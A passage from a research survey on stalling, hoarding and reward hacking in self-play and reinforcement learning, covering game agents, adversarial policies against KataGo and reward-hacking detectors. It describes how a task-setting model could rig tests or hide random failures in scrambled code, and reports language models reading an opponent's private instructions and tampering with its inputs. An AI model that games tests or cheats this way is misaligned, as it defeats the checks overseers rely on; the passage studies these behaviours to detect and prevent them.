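Self-play games nevertheless lasted only about 730 turns on average. With an average that low, no more than 36% of games could have reached the turn limit even if every other game had ended immediately, so the real share must be lower.

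The finished agent then played on the game's public ladder for two months, where it came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. All 1,069 of its rated games against humans ended in a win or a loss. These results show that it could finish off strong opponents, but human players also attack, so the games don't directly test how it would play against an opponent who only waited.

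The rules of the game probably helped prevent stalling. Waiting produces soldiers, but a player who takes more land produces them faster, so a passive player falls behind. The rewards also sum to zero, so one copy can profit from a truce only if the other loses.

Straka and colleagues also made sure that the agent found early wins. With the generals at their normal distance of at least 17 steps, a beginner moving at random almost never captured one. They therefore started training with the generals two to six steps apart and widened the gap each time the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random player. This very weak opponent was used only to measure progress, and the agent learned from games against itself.

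Unlike Wang and Soatto, Straka and colleagues used no pool of past opponents. They kept a running average of the agent's parameters over roughly the last thousand training rounds and used the averaged version for the ladder. They expected it to retain skills against styles of play that the latest version no longer met. From round 4,000 onwards, the averaged version led the latest one by a mean of 65 Elo points, although the lead had shrunk to 32 by round 39,000. The lead would fit an agent that forgets old opponents, but averaging also smooths out random changes between rounds. Straka and colleagues leave open why averaging helps.

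### What shaping did in Generals.io

Straka and colleagues also trained four smaller agents with shaped reward and four with outcome reward alone, each on one graphics processor. After 24 hours, the shaped agents were rated 150 Elo points higher on average, which corresponds to an expected score of about 70% against the others. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63%, and the best agent without shaping was rated above two of the four shaped agents.

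The final agent trained on roughly ten times as many turns of play as the agents in this comparison. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to narrow further with more training, but the comparison stops at 48 hours. It also measures only strength, not behaviour, so the agents without shaping may have been slower to learn because they stalled, or because it is hard to tell from a single result at the end of a 700-turn game which moves were good.

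In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an earlier Generals.io agent to imitate recorded games, then continued with self-play and potential-based reward shaping. They report that without the shaping, self-play had the opposite fault and settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The shaped agent won 71.9% of its games against the unshaped one.

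Copies naturally become too aggressive if neither has learned to defend, because attacks then often succeed and each copy has little reason to do anything else. The problem should disappear once one of them learns to hold off an attack and strike back at an empty base. This may have happened during the longer training of the 2026 agent, which reached a much higher level on outcome reward alone and beat its predecessor in 22 of 23 games. But the two projects also differed in their networks, starting points and computing power, so the extra training may not explain the improvement.

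### Language models that play themselves

Language models can train by self-play on games written out as text. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three such games: tic-tac-toe, a small version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a trading game. One model played both sides and received a reward of 1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. The paper compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents: a player that moved at random and two existing language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

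The learner's performance collapsed when it trained against a random player. When it trained against either of two fixed language models, it improved at first and then levelled off. Self-play led to better results than training against any of these three opponents on a mix of games and reasoning tests.

Liu and colleagues also report that the model trained against Gemini won 0% of its games against Gemini at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. At the same steps, the self-play model won between 50% and 53% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. They interpret the rising win rate as a sign that the first model was exploiting a fixed opponent, and the steady win rate as a sign that self-play continued to challenge the second.

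The win rates alone do not support that reading. Ordinary learning could also produce a rise from 0% to 62.5%, and two nearly identical players will win about equally often whether they are improving, standing still or cycling through the same strategies. The results on other tasks are better evidence that self-play taught the model more. In the Gemini series, the learner had no wins at step 16 but went on to beat Gemini in most games, so an opponent that is too strong at first does not always stop an agent from learning.

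Self-play also produced a degenerate strategy in these experiments. When Liu and colleagues used a simpler training method, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and the model answered with bare moves such as "bet".

They attribute this to noise in the learning signal, which they reduced by keeping a separate average result for each role in each game. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and whoever moves first wins 60% of games and loses the rest. The first player then averages 0.2 and the second −0.2, even if both play equally well. Without separate averages, training favours the first player's moves and discourages the second player's, whatever their quality. Subtracting the role's average from each result shows how much better or worse than usual that player did.

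When the model stopped reasoning and gave only its moves, its opponent did too, because the opponent was the same model. An outside opponent that kept reasoning might have punished those moves.

### Draws and the learning signal

Draws are a particular concern when a model plays itself, because two equal players often draw and a draw gives both a reward of 0. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how often this happened. They had a language model write 26 new games in the style of the three that Liu and colleagues used, and produced many variants of each. Four models first learned to imitate a larger model's play, then trained by self-play for 200 steps on either the three original games or the enlarged collection.

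The table shows the percentage of games drawn in the first and last 20 steps. All these runs calculated the learning signal with the separate averages that Liu and colleagues introduced.

| Model | Three games, start | Three games, end | Enlarged collection, start | Enlarged collection, end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.1 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5 | 30.7 | 4.2 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 12.7 | 29.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
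| GLM-4-9B | 9.9 | 30.7 | 3.0 | 12.5 |

A broad collection of games kept draws much rarer, but the draw rate still at least roughly doubled in every row of the table. Li and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the collection removes the problem. With a new method of calculating the learning signal, draws fell from 7.4% to 5.3% for the smallest model and rose for the other three. The 200 steps are too few to show where the draw rates would have levelled off.

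More draws need not mean more stalling. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, and learning to do so is progress.

Draws can still slow later learning, because training compares the results of repeated plays of the same game. If the program plays a game five times and draws every time, the results don't show which moves were better. This happens in only about one in 400 sets of five when 30% of plays are draws, but in 59% of sets when 90% are. An average draw rate of 30% across three games could therefore hide a serious problem in one of them, since 90% draws in one game and none in the other two would give the same average.

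Li and colleagues' method of calculating the signal never gives a draw a weight of exactly zero, but they correctly note that this does not solve the problem. When every available move leads to the same result, the weights contribute only noise that averages to zero.

The reported results do not show that the extra draws stopped the models from learning. The smallest model was tested against another language model on variants it had not trained on. On the three original games, self-play raised its share of short match series won from 26.7% to 33.5%. On the enlarged collection, the share rose from 39.7% to 42.5%. The second model was stronger, but most of its lead came from imitation, and the first model, which drew more often, gained more from self-play. This does not show that draws help learning, because the two runs also calculated the signal differently and stopped at different points.

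Li and colleagues tried from the start to exclude games prone to draws. They required at least 25% of test matches between two simple programs, each maximising its own score, to end in a win. They also warned the model that wrote the games that if no trade in a trading game benefits both players, two sensible players will refuse every offer and draw.

The test may be too lenient for trading games. The winner is the player whose holdings grew more, so a player who wants to win should refuse a trade that helps the opponent more, even a profitable one. The test programs accept such trades because they consider only their own gains. Agents that learn from wins and losses may learn to trade much less.

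### A task-setter that can win without teaching

In another kind of self-play, one player sets problems for the other. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one language model take both roles. As the challenger, it planted a bug in a real software project and weakened the tests that would have caught it. As the solver, it tried to repair the bug, receiving a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure.

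The challenger received a reward of −1 if the bug was invalid, −0.8 if all or none of the solver's attempts succeeded, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded. This was meant to encourage bugs that were hard but not impossible to solve.

The solver typically made eight attempts at each bug. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the challenger's average reward for a valid bug is:

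1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The last term is the penalty for cases in which no attempt succeeds. The total peaks at about 0.37 when p is about 0.26, close to the value of around 0.2 that Wei and colleagues give. A challenger that can hold the success rate there has nothing more to gain, even if the solver learns nothing.

Wei and colleagues describe how a challenger could make the solver pass with a chosen probability whatever the solver does, so that the solver's best response is to do nothing. If the challenger controls the tests, it can write one that passes at random with that probability. If the tests have to give the same answer each time, it can base the random choice on the text of the solver's code. If it cannot change the tests, it can put the random failure into the program and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver cannot find it.

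A more limited challenger could keep setting one narrow kind of problem and adjust its difficulty, for example by asking for the product of longer and longer numbers. It could also chain ordinary problems together and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver gets each of six problems right 80% of the time, it gets all six right 26% of the time, which is very near the best value for the challenger. The solver learns nothing outside that narrow range.

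As with hoarding, the agents keep earning reward while the contest makes no progress. The weakness is that one player designs the contest, which neither player can do in Go or Generals.io. Making the rewards sum to zero would not fix this, because they are already close to it. When some attempts solve a valid bug and others do not, the two roles' rewards add up to only 0.2s, where s is the fraction of attempts that solve it.

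The analysis describes what could happen, but in the actual training the model improved by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks of real software problems. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on problems written or selected by people, and did better than a model that only repaired bugs saved from earlier self-play. The last result suggests that a task-setter that keeps learning is better than a fixed set of tasks, although the repair-only model also got no practice at creating bugs.

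Another test suggests that the challenger was far from using the strategies in the analysis. When Wei and colleagues removed the solver's success rate from the challenger's reward, leaving only a reward for valid bugs, the results barely changed. The challenger had therefore probably learned little about controlling the difficulty. A simpler problem did appear when the instructions merely asked for a bug. The model tended to make trivial one-line changes that taught the solver little. Asking it to remove large pieces of code, or to undo changes from the project's history, worked better.

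Wei and colleagues therefore advise against pushing this kind of self-play to its limit. They recommend basing the tasks on varied real code and keeping the challenger close to its original instructions.

### Where self-play helped

The clearest successes came in two-player games where the reward was based on the result or the game's own rules and the agents had help getting their first wins. The Generals.io agent started training with the two bases close together, and the MiniHedgemony agents first practised against scripts. The stronger of the two projects did not use a pool of past opponents, so such a pool was not essential.

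Passive play appeared where the players' total reward was lower if they fought than if they left one another alone. The penalties in MiniHedgemony had this effect, and by the calculation above, so does the scoring of four-player Pommerman. In those conditions, training against a learning opponent does not prevent passive play, because the opponent has the same incentive to wait.

The comparison runs across very different games, and the Pommerman result is a single remark. Liu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues directly compared fixed opponents or tasks with learning ones, but they measured how well their models performed, not how often they waited. Their results are good evidence that self-play can teach more than a fixed opponent, but do not show how often it stops an agent from stalling once it has learned to.

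## How stalling and hoarding are detected

Win rates don't reveal stalling whenever waiting is a good way to win. In Pommerman, agents won more often as they moved less, and Weil and colleagues noticed the change by counting actions. They conclude that judging an agent in this game requires examining its behaviour as well as its win rate.

Training reward can rise even when an agent isn't learning to win. A hoarding agent earns more shaped reward as it gets better at hoarding. With outcome reward, an agent that goes from losing every game to stalling for draws raises its average from −1 to 0, the same rise as if it had learned to win half its games and lose the rest.

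### What to measure during play

Researchers can calculate more informative measures from a log of each game's actions, positions, resources and rewards.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Game length | Average steps per game, separately for wins, draws and losses |
| Timeout rate | Games that reach the time limit ÷ all games |
| Idle share | Steps on which the agent does nothing ÷ all its steps |
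| Repetition | Steps spent in a repeating cycle of actions ÷ all its steps |
| Ground covered | Different positions visited in a fixed number of steps |
| Spending rate | Resources spent ÷ resources gathered |
| Reward gap | Change in shaped reward compared with change in win rate during training |

In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents on the opening of Pokémon Red and found that 28.4% of the agents' actions did nothing. That share fell to 7.5% after the researchers penalised repeated button presses and removed two menu buttons.

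They also calculated the entropy of the actions, which measures how evenly an agent uses its options:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of steps on which the agent takes action a. An agent that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that uses four actions equally has 2 bits. Mudireddy and Patibandla report that entropy rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits. However, the action shares they give for the earlier agents imply at least 1.9 bits, so the 1.21 figure must be wrong or come from different data.

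Entropy also ignores the order of actions. An agent that alternates between left and right steps has the same entropy as one that walks fifty steps left and then fifty right. Some of the Pokémon agents paced between two squares because each move earned a small reward. The number of different positions visited is a better measure of pacing. When the researchers gave the agent a map of where it had been, the average per game rose from 34.2 to 48.1, and steps per position fell from 4.8 to 3.1. Weil and colleagues instead counted the positions visited within 20 steps, which makes short and long games easier to compare.

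Mudireddy and Patibandla classed a game as a loop if the agent visited one position more than 10 times or triggered a repeated-action detector more than 20 times. After they added penalties for revisiting positions and repeating actions, loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7% of games. But the penalties targeted the behaviour being measured, so the fall does not show that the agents played better. At least one behavioural measure should stay out of the reward to serve as an independent check.

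The spending rate can also miss hoarding. A StarCraft player who gathers 5,000 minerals and spends 4,500 has a rate of 90%, and one who only mines has a rate of 0%. But a player who hoards for twenty minutes and then spends everything at once has a rate of 100%. The average unspent stock during the game would reveal the delay, and a list of purchases would show whether the spending helped.

A single correlation between shaped reward and results can understate the reward gap. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on rewards that only approximated the true goal. In most of their cases, the approximate and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, yet some agents scored worse on the true goal as they scored better on the approximation. Plotting shaped reward and win rate throughout training is therefore safer, because it can show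 where one rises without the other.

### Two agents that win 90% of their games

Suppose two agents each play 1,000 games against the same opponent. A game lasts at most 800 steps, and a win scores 1, a timeout 0 and a loss −1. The figures below are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wins | 90% | 90% |
| Losses | 9% | 1% |
| Timeouts | 1% | 9% |
| Average outcome reward | 0.81 | 0.89 |
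| Average game length | 210 steps | 520 steps |
| Idle share | 8% | 61% |
| Positions visited per 20 steps | 11 | 2 |
| Spending rate | 92% | 35% |

Agent B earns more reward because it turns most of its potential losses into timeouts. It is also slow in the games it finishes. Timeouts contribute 72 steps to its average game length of 520, so its other games last about 490 steps, more than twice as long as agent A's.

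Agent B probably waits for its opponent to make mistakes and gathers resources it doesn't need. But these figures do not show whether the cause is the reward, the opponent or a lack of skill, and waiting may be the best way to play against this opponent.

### How many games to play

Small differences in timeout rates are hard to detect. If two agents have true rates of p₁ and p₂, the number of games needed from each is approximately:

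n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To distinguish a 5% timeout rate from a 10% rate, each agent has to play about 430 games. With only 100 games each, the chance of detecting the difference is about 27%. The difference between agents A and B is larger (1% versus 9%), so about 110 games each are enough.

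These numbers apply to two particular agents. A claim about a training method also requires several training runs, because stalling may appear in some runs and not others. If a method produces a stalling agent in 20% of runs, a team that trains five agents has a 33% chance of getting none that stall.

### Finding the cause

To test whether an agent can finish a game, researchers can start it in a winning position. If it wins promptly, it probably struggles to reach such positions. If it keeps harvesting resources instead, its shaped reward may exceed the reward for winning, or it may have no incentive to win sooner. An agent that has never won may also fail because the position is unfamiliar. Starting it at several distances from victory can help identify this problem, since an agent that can win from two moves away but not from twenty probably needs more practice at finishing.

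*CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for cheating by AI agents, includes a task that could serve as a model for detecting stalling. The agent starts from one of 20 favourable Go positions, which the designers checked with repeated computer searches, and has at most eight moves to make the opponent resign. It does not win if it reaches the move limit or if the game ends because both players pass, so it gains nothing by holding on to its advantage.

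The number of moves allowed should depend on the position. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) uses mazes whose shortest solutions range from 9 to 106 actions, and allows three times as many actions as the shortest solution takes. A fixed limit of 100 actions would have given an agent about eleven times as many as it needed in the easiest maze and too few in the hardest.

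To separate slow play from stalling, researchers can replay the timed-out games from the same starting positions with twice the time limit. If most of them end in wins, the agent was only slow. If they time out again, it was probably stalling or unable to finish. An agent that sees the clock may behave oddly at clock values it never saw in training, so it may need retraining under the longer limit.

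Testing an agent against different opponents can reveal different weaknesses. An opponent that stands still makes few mistakes and doesn't punish the agent's, so an agent that relies on its opponent's mistakes will time out. A stronger opponent shows whether the agent can cope when waiting is dangerous. An unfamiliar opponent of similar strength shows whether the agent depends on its training opponent's habits, as the refined Pommerman agents seemed to. An active agent with the same win rate against the original opponent should play all these opponents too. If it also does badly, the opponents may just be harder.

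Researchers can look for the part of the reward that causes stalling or hoarding by removing one part at a time and retraining, but this takes many training runs. Huang and Ontañón's MicroRTS reward had eight parts, so testing the full reward and each removal with ten random seeds would take 90 runs. The test can also miss a cause. If harvesting and delivering resources each earn enough reward to make hoarding worthwhile, the agent will still hoard when only one of them is removed.

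Varying several features together avoids this problem. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) varied how often the reward came, how well it matched the true goal and how complex it was. They tested all eight combinations in five environments with 15 seeds each, for a total of 600 runs. A close match to the goal reduced reward hacking by 31.2%, and frequent rewards reduced it by 18.7%. The two together reduced it by a further 7.6%, an effect that changing one feature at a time would have missed. Frequent rewards can help when they match the goal and still cause hoarding when they don't, so this result need not conflict with the MicroRTS evidence.

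### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

Researchers can test an agent only against opponents they think of, unless they train an opponent to look for weaknesses. To do this, they freeze the agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it. This opponent is called an exploiter, and its strategy is often called an adversarial policy. Some projects also use exploiters while the agent is still training.

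Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play over at least 680 million steps. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for the result of the game. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never learned to stand, but the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

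Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's real position from the runner by feeding it a fixed one. The runner won 99% of games against the new blocker under this condition, so the blocker had been winning by confusing the runner rather than by getting in its way. Against the normal blocker, the runner did worse without the real position and lost 78% of games.

A blocker wins whenever the runner fails to cross, so the new blocker was not stalling. But the experiment shows that testing against one passive opponent is not enough. A blocker that applied no force to its joints won less than 1% of games, so someone who tested only against that blocker would have concluded that the runner could handle an inactive opponent.

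Training the runner further against the new blocker reduced that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained against only the new blocker lost its ability to play against the normal one. A runner retrained against both did better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained another set of blockers against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first new blocker originally had, but they did it by tripping the runner.

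Those robots were not especially skilled, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried the method on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The exploiter played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as its win rate rose. It learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

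The first exploiter beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without searching ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game with the exploiter ahead under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the exploiter lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Another exploiter, trained against this protected version, lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against the unprotected version it won 97.3%, and it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions. Amateur players could beat the exploiter. KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring,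 so its estimate gave no warning.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they alternated between training an exploiter and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table shows how newly trained exploiters did against each defence. The result for May 2023 comes from Wang and colleagues.

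| Defence | Exploiter | Positions searched by the defender | Exploiter's wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Practice positions, May 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New attack using a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
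| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The exploiter that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. KataGo also learned to beat each fixed exploiter with fairly little compute. But every defence failed against some new exploiter, usually one using a variation of the same ring. A winning exploiter therefore proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only have needed more training or a different starting point.

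Neither project was looking for stalling, and an exploiter trained to win could easily miss it. Gleave and colleagues gave their exploiters a negative reward for ties as well as losses, so an agent that almost never loses but often lets the clock run out would look robust against them. To search for stalling, researchers could reward the exploiter when the agent fails to finish the game from a winning position.

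Researchers could also search for situations that reveal these behaviors instead of training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for a varied set of game settings in which an agent performs badly, and presents it as faster than attacks like the one on KataGo because it trains no new agent. A similar search could look for starting positions from which an agent should win but times out.

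### Automated detectors

Pan and colleagues made an early attempt to detect bad behaviour without seeing the true reward. They built nine flawed rewards for traffic control, epidemic policy, blood sugar treatment and an Atari game. In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the agent was rewarded for a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the merging cars for good, which let the more numerous cars on the motorway drive faster.

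Some detectors compare a suspect policy with a trusted one that a person has judged acceptable. They run the suspect policy and, at regular steps, measure the gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. The suspicion score is either the average gap or the difference between the largest and smallest gaps.

Pan and colleagues measured how often each detector gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Across five tasks the results ranged from 45% to 89%, and each detector fell below 60% on at least one task. On the task with the stopped cars, the two detectors based on the average gap reached only 53% and 55%, while the one based on the spread reached 71%. These percentages are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

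Distance from a trusted policy also doesn't show whether the difference is good or bad. A detector that flagged every departure from human play would have flagged AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players thought the person placing the stones might have made a mistake, but the move turned out to be brilliant, and Dharna and colleagues recount it as an example of AI creativity.

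Shihab and colleagues combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 games and simulated tasks that three experts had labelled. About 78% of the cases flagged were real reward hacking, and the detectors found about 82% of all real cases. The 78% figure depends on how common reward hacking is, which was 21.3% of cases in this test. The detectors would raise a false alarm in about 6% of cases without reward hacking. At these rates, if only 2% of an agent's games involved stalling, roughly four out of five alarms would be false.

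Three of the detectors seem relevant to stalling, but each would need changes:

- One compares the ratio of training reward to true reward with its usual value. If a draw counts as 0, the ratio has no value in exactly the games that time out.
- Another looks for a falling correlation between the two rewards over 50 steps. An outcome reward arrives only at the end, so the comparison has to run across games instead of within one.
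- A third learns which actions normally follow which, and flags sequences that are hard to predict. An agent that idles for hundreds of steps is very easy to predict, so the detector should flag unusually predictable sequences as well.

Shihab and colleagues also simulated a competitive game in which agents won 89% of the time but scored only 23% for quality of play. Their detectors need a definition of the true goal, and win rate alone would have been the wrong definition for this game.

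A more recent approach avoids expert labels by deliberately giving models ways to cheat that a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a small file system to a collection of text games for language models. In two-player games, one file contained the opponent's private instructions and another let the model insert text into what the opponent saw. The program recorded a hack whenever a model used either file. Across twelve models, 17.5% of three-game series included reading the opponent's instructions, and 3.8% included tampering with what the opponent saw.

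In further tests, Roth and colleagues told five models that their opponent was very weak, very capable or cutting-edge. This hardly changed how often most of the models cheated. The opponent played the same way whatever the description, so the result does not show how training against weak players would affect a model.

Designers could test for hoarding in the same way, by adding a resource that earns the agent shaped reward but cannot help it win, and recording how much the agent collects. The count would be exact, but the test would miss kinds of hoarding that the designers had not anticipated.

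### False alarms

Game length alone can make a stronger agent look worse, because better play sometimes takes longer. Against the training script, Weil and colleagues' imitation-trained Pommerman agents won more often with the two-player search than with the fixed-script search, but their games averaged 246 steps instead of 189.

Strict thresholds can also produce false positives. *VideoGameBench* (2025) treats a model as stuck after more than 100 steps on an identical screen, which is a reasonable way to save money on hopeless runs. But in a game with long pauses, a rule like this could wrongly count a player as stuck while they wait behind a wall for an enemy to pass.

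In *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026), simulated agents counted as stuck when they tried to move but barely changed position for 25 steps. They counted as free again only after moving successfully for 30 steps in a row. Agents often managed 28 or 29 steps before one failure reset the count, so the log showed long stalls while they were moving almost normally. The replacement rule required 24 successful steps out of the last 30. An agent that moves successfully on 95% of steps has about a 21% chance of passing the old test in any given 30 steps, and a more than 99% chance of passing the new one.

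In the Atari game Riverraid, the player flies a plane up a river and normally scores by shooting enemies. Pan and colleagues instead rewarded agents for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and earned more of the game's real points by passing checkpoints, but they also shot less, which might look like stalling. Some other agents did stall, having found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on around it. Both groups survived for a long time and rarely fired, so distance flown could distinguish them but survival time and shots fired could not.

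## Trials of changes to the reward, the time limit and the rules

When an agent stalls or hoards, changing the reward, the time limit or the rules is often easier than finding a better opponent. Some of these changes take a single line of code, but most have side effects, and a change that stops one kind of delay can encourage another.

### Potential-based shaping

Suppose a designer wants to reward harvesting, to help a beginner learn, without making it worthwhile to harvest for ever. Potential-based shaping does this by giving every state of the game a score, called its potential and written Φ. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

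F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. If the potential is 0.2 for each resource in stock and γ is 1, the agent gains 0.2 when it harvests a resource and loses 0.2 when it spends one.

Over a whole game, these extra rewards cancel. With γ = 1 and a game that passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_N, they add up to:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

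The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the discounted total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence the starting state, so if the designer sets the final potential to zero, every way of playing earns the same total. An agent that gathers 50 resources gains 10 points along the way and loses all 10 when the game ends.

In the earlier hoarding example, an agent with γ = 0.99 earned 0.2 per step by harvesting, so waiting for ever was worth 20, while an immediate win was worth 10. If the designer instead treats the 0.2 as the potential of each stored resource, the first harvest earns 0.198, the fiftieth earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns nothing. Every later harvest gives a negative reward, because discounting the stockpile's potential takes away more than the new resource adds. Waiting for ever is then worth 0, so the agent should attack.

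Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a potential-based reward never changes which policies are best, because it lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, the state's potential Φ(s). They also proved that an added reward of any other form may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about how the game works.

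Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back earn 1 point in total, so the rider can gain points for ever by repeating the pair. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, the move back loses an extra 3 points, and the pair loses 2. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a learning agent was rewarded for cycling towards a goal but not penalised for cycling away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

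The theorem also implies that if stalling is the best policy under the outcome reward, it remains the best policy after potential-based shaping. The outmatched agent in the attack-or-wait model should therefore still hold out for a draw, whatever potential the designer chooses. Müller and Kudenko (2025) make a related point in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, that any incentive to finish in a goal state has to come from the original reward.

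### The last state of the game

The cancellation fails if the final potential is not zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. If these potentials are not set to zero, the agent prefers the second ending whenever γ is above about 0.1.

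The potential must also be zero when an episode ends at a time limit. Otherwise, an agent with γ = 1 and 100 resources in stock keeps 20 points at the cut-off, twice the reward for winning in the hoarding example. DeepMind's StarCraft agents trained on the running score had a similar problem. Apart from discounting, changes in a score have exactly the form of a potential difference, but the final score was not subtracted at the end, so the agents kept the reward for whatever they had mined. Subtracting it would have removed the incentive to mine, but it would also have given every policy the same total reward, because those agents had no reward for winning.

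If the algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption, the designer should keep the potential at the cut-off rather than set it to zero. Such an algorithm adds its own estimate of the next state's value at that point, and shaping has already lowered that estimate by Φ(s′). Setting the potential to zero would therefore penalize the agent twice for its stockpile.

Even a correct potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid using the ideal potential, which is the true value of each square. When the agent's initial estimate for every action was 1 or −1, it had not settled on a route after 100,000 steps. An initial estimate of 0.01 worked best. They suggest adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, which has a similar effect to choosing better initial estimates.

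That constant does not change the best policy, but it changes the reward for ending the game. Early in training, the shaping can therefore push an agent to end the game in any way it can, or to stall by avoiding every ending, including a win.

### Potentials when several agents learn

In a game between learners, there may be no single best policy for reward shaping to preserve. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, and used a small cooperative game to test how it affects which equilibrium the agents reach.

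The first agent in this game chooses between a safe branch, worth 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the two agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones. Without shaping, they reached the best result 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching actions raised this to 100%, and one that favoured mismatched actions cut it to 0%. With the second potential, the agents took the safe branch. They never settled on mismatching, because that is not an equilibrium. But they did learn to mismatch when Devlin and Kudenko rewarded mismatching directly, with a reward that was not potential-based.

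The equilibria of this game also depend on the potential of the last state. Grześ showed that if the game ends as soon as the agents match or mismatch, and the mismatched state keeps a large potential, mismatching becomes a new equilibrium.

Potential-based rewards mostly help with hoarding. In the earlier table of two hoarders, making the harvest reward potential-based lowers the value of mutual waiting from 20 to 0 for each agent, so attacking becomes clearly better. A truce that comes from the outcome reward, as in four-player Pommerman, is harder to remove. If such a truce is an equilibrium, a good potential may steer learners away from it, but it remains an equilibrium that they can still reach.

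Evidence for these effects in large games is thin, since the Generals.io experiments with shaping did not measure hoarding.

### Subtracting the opponent's reward

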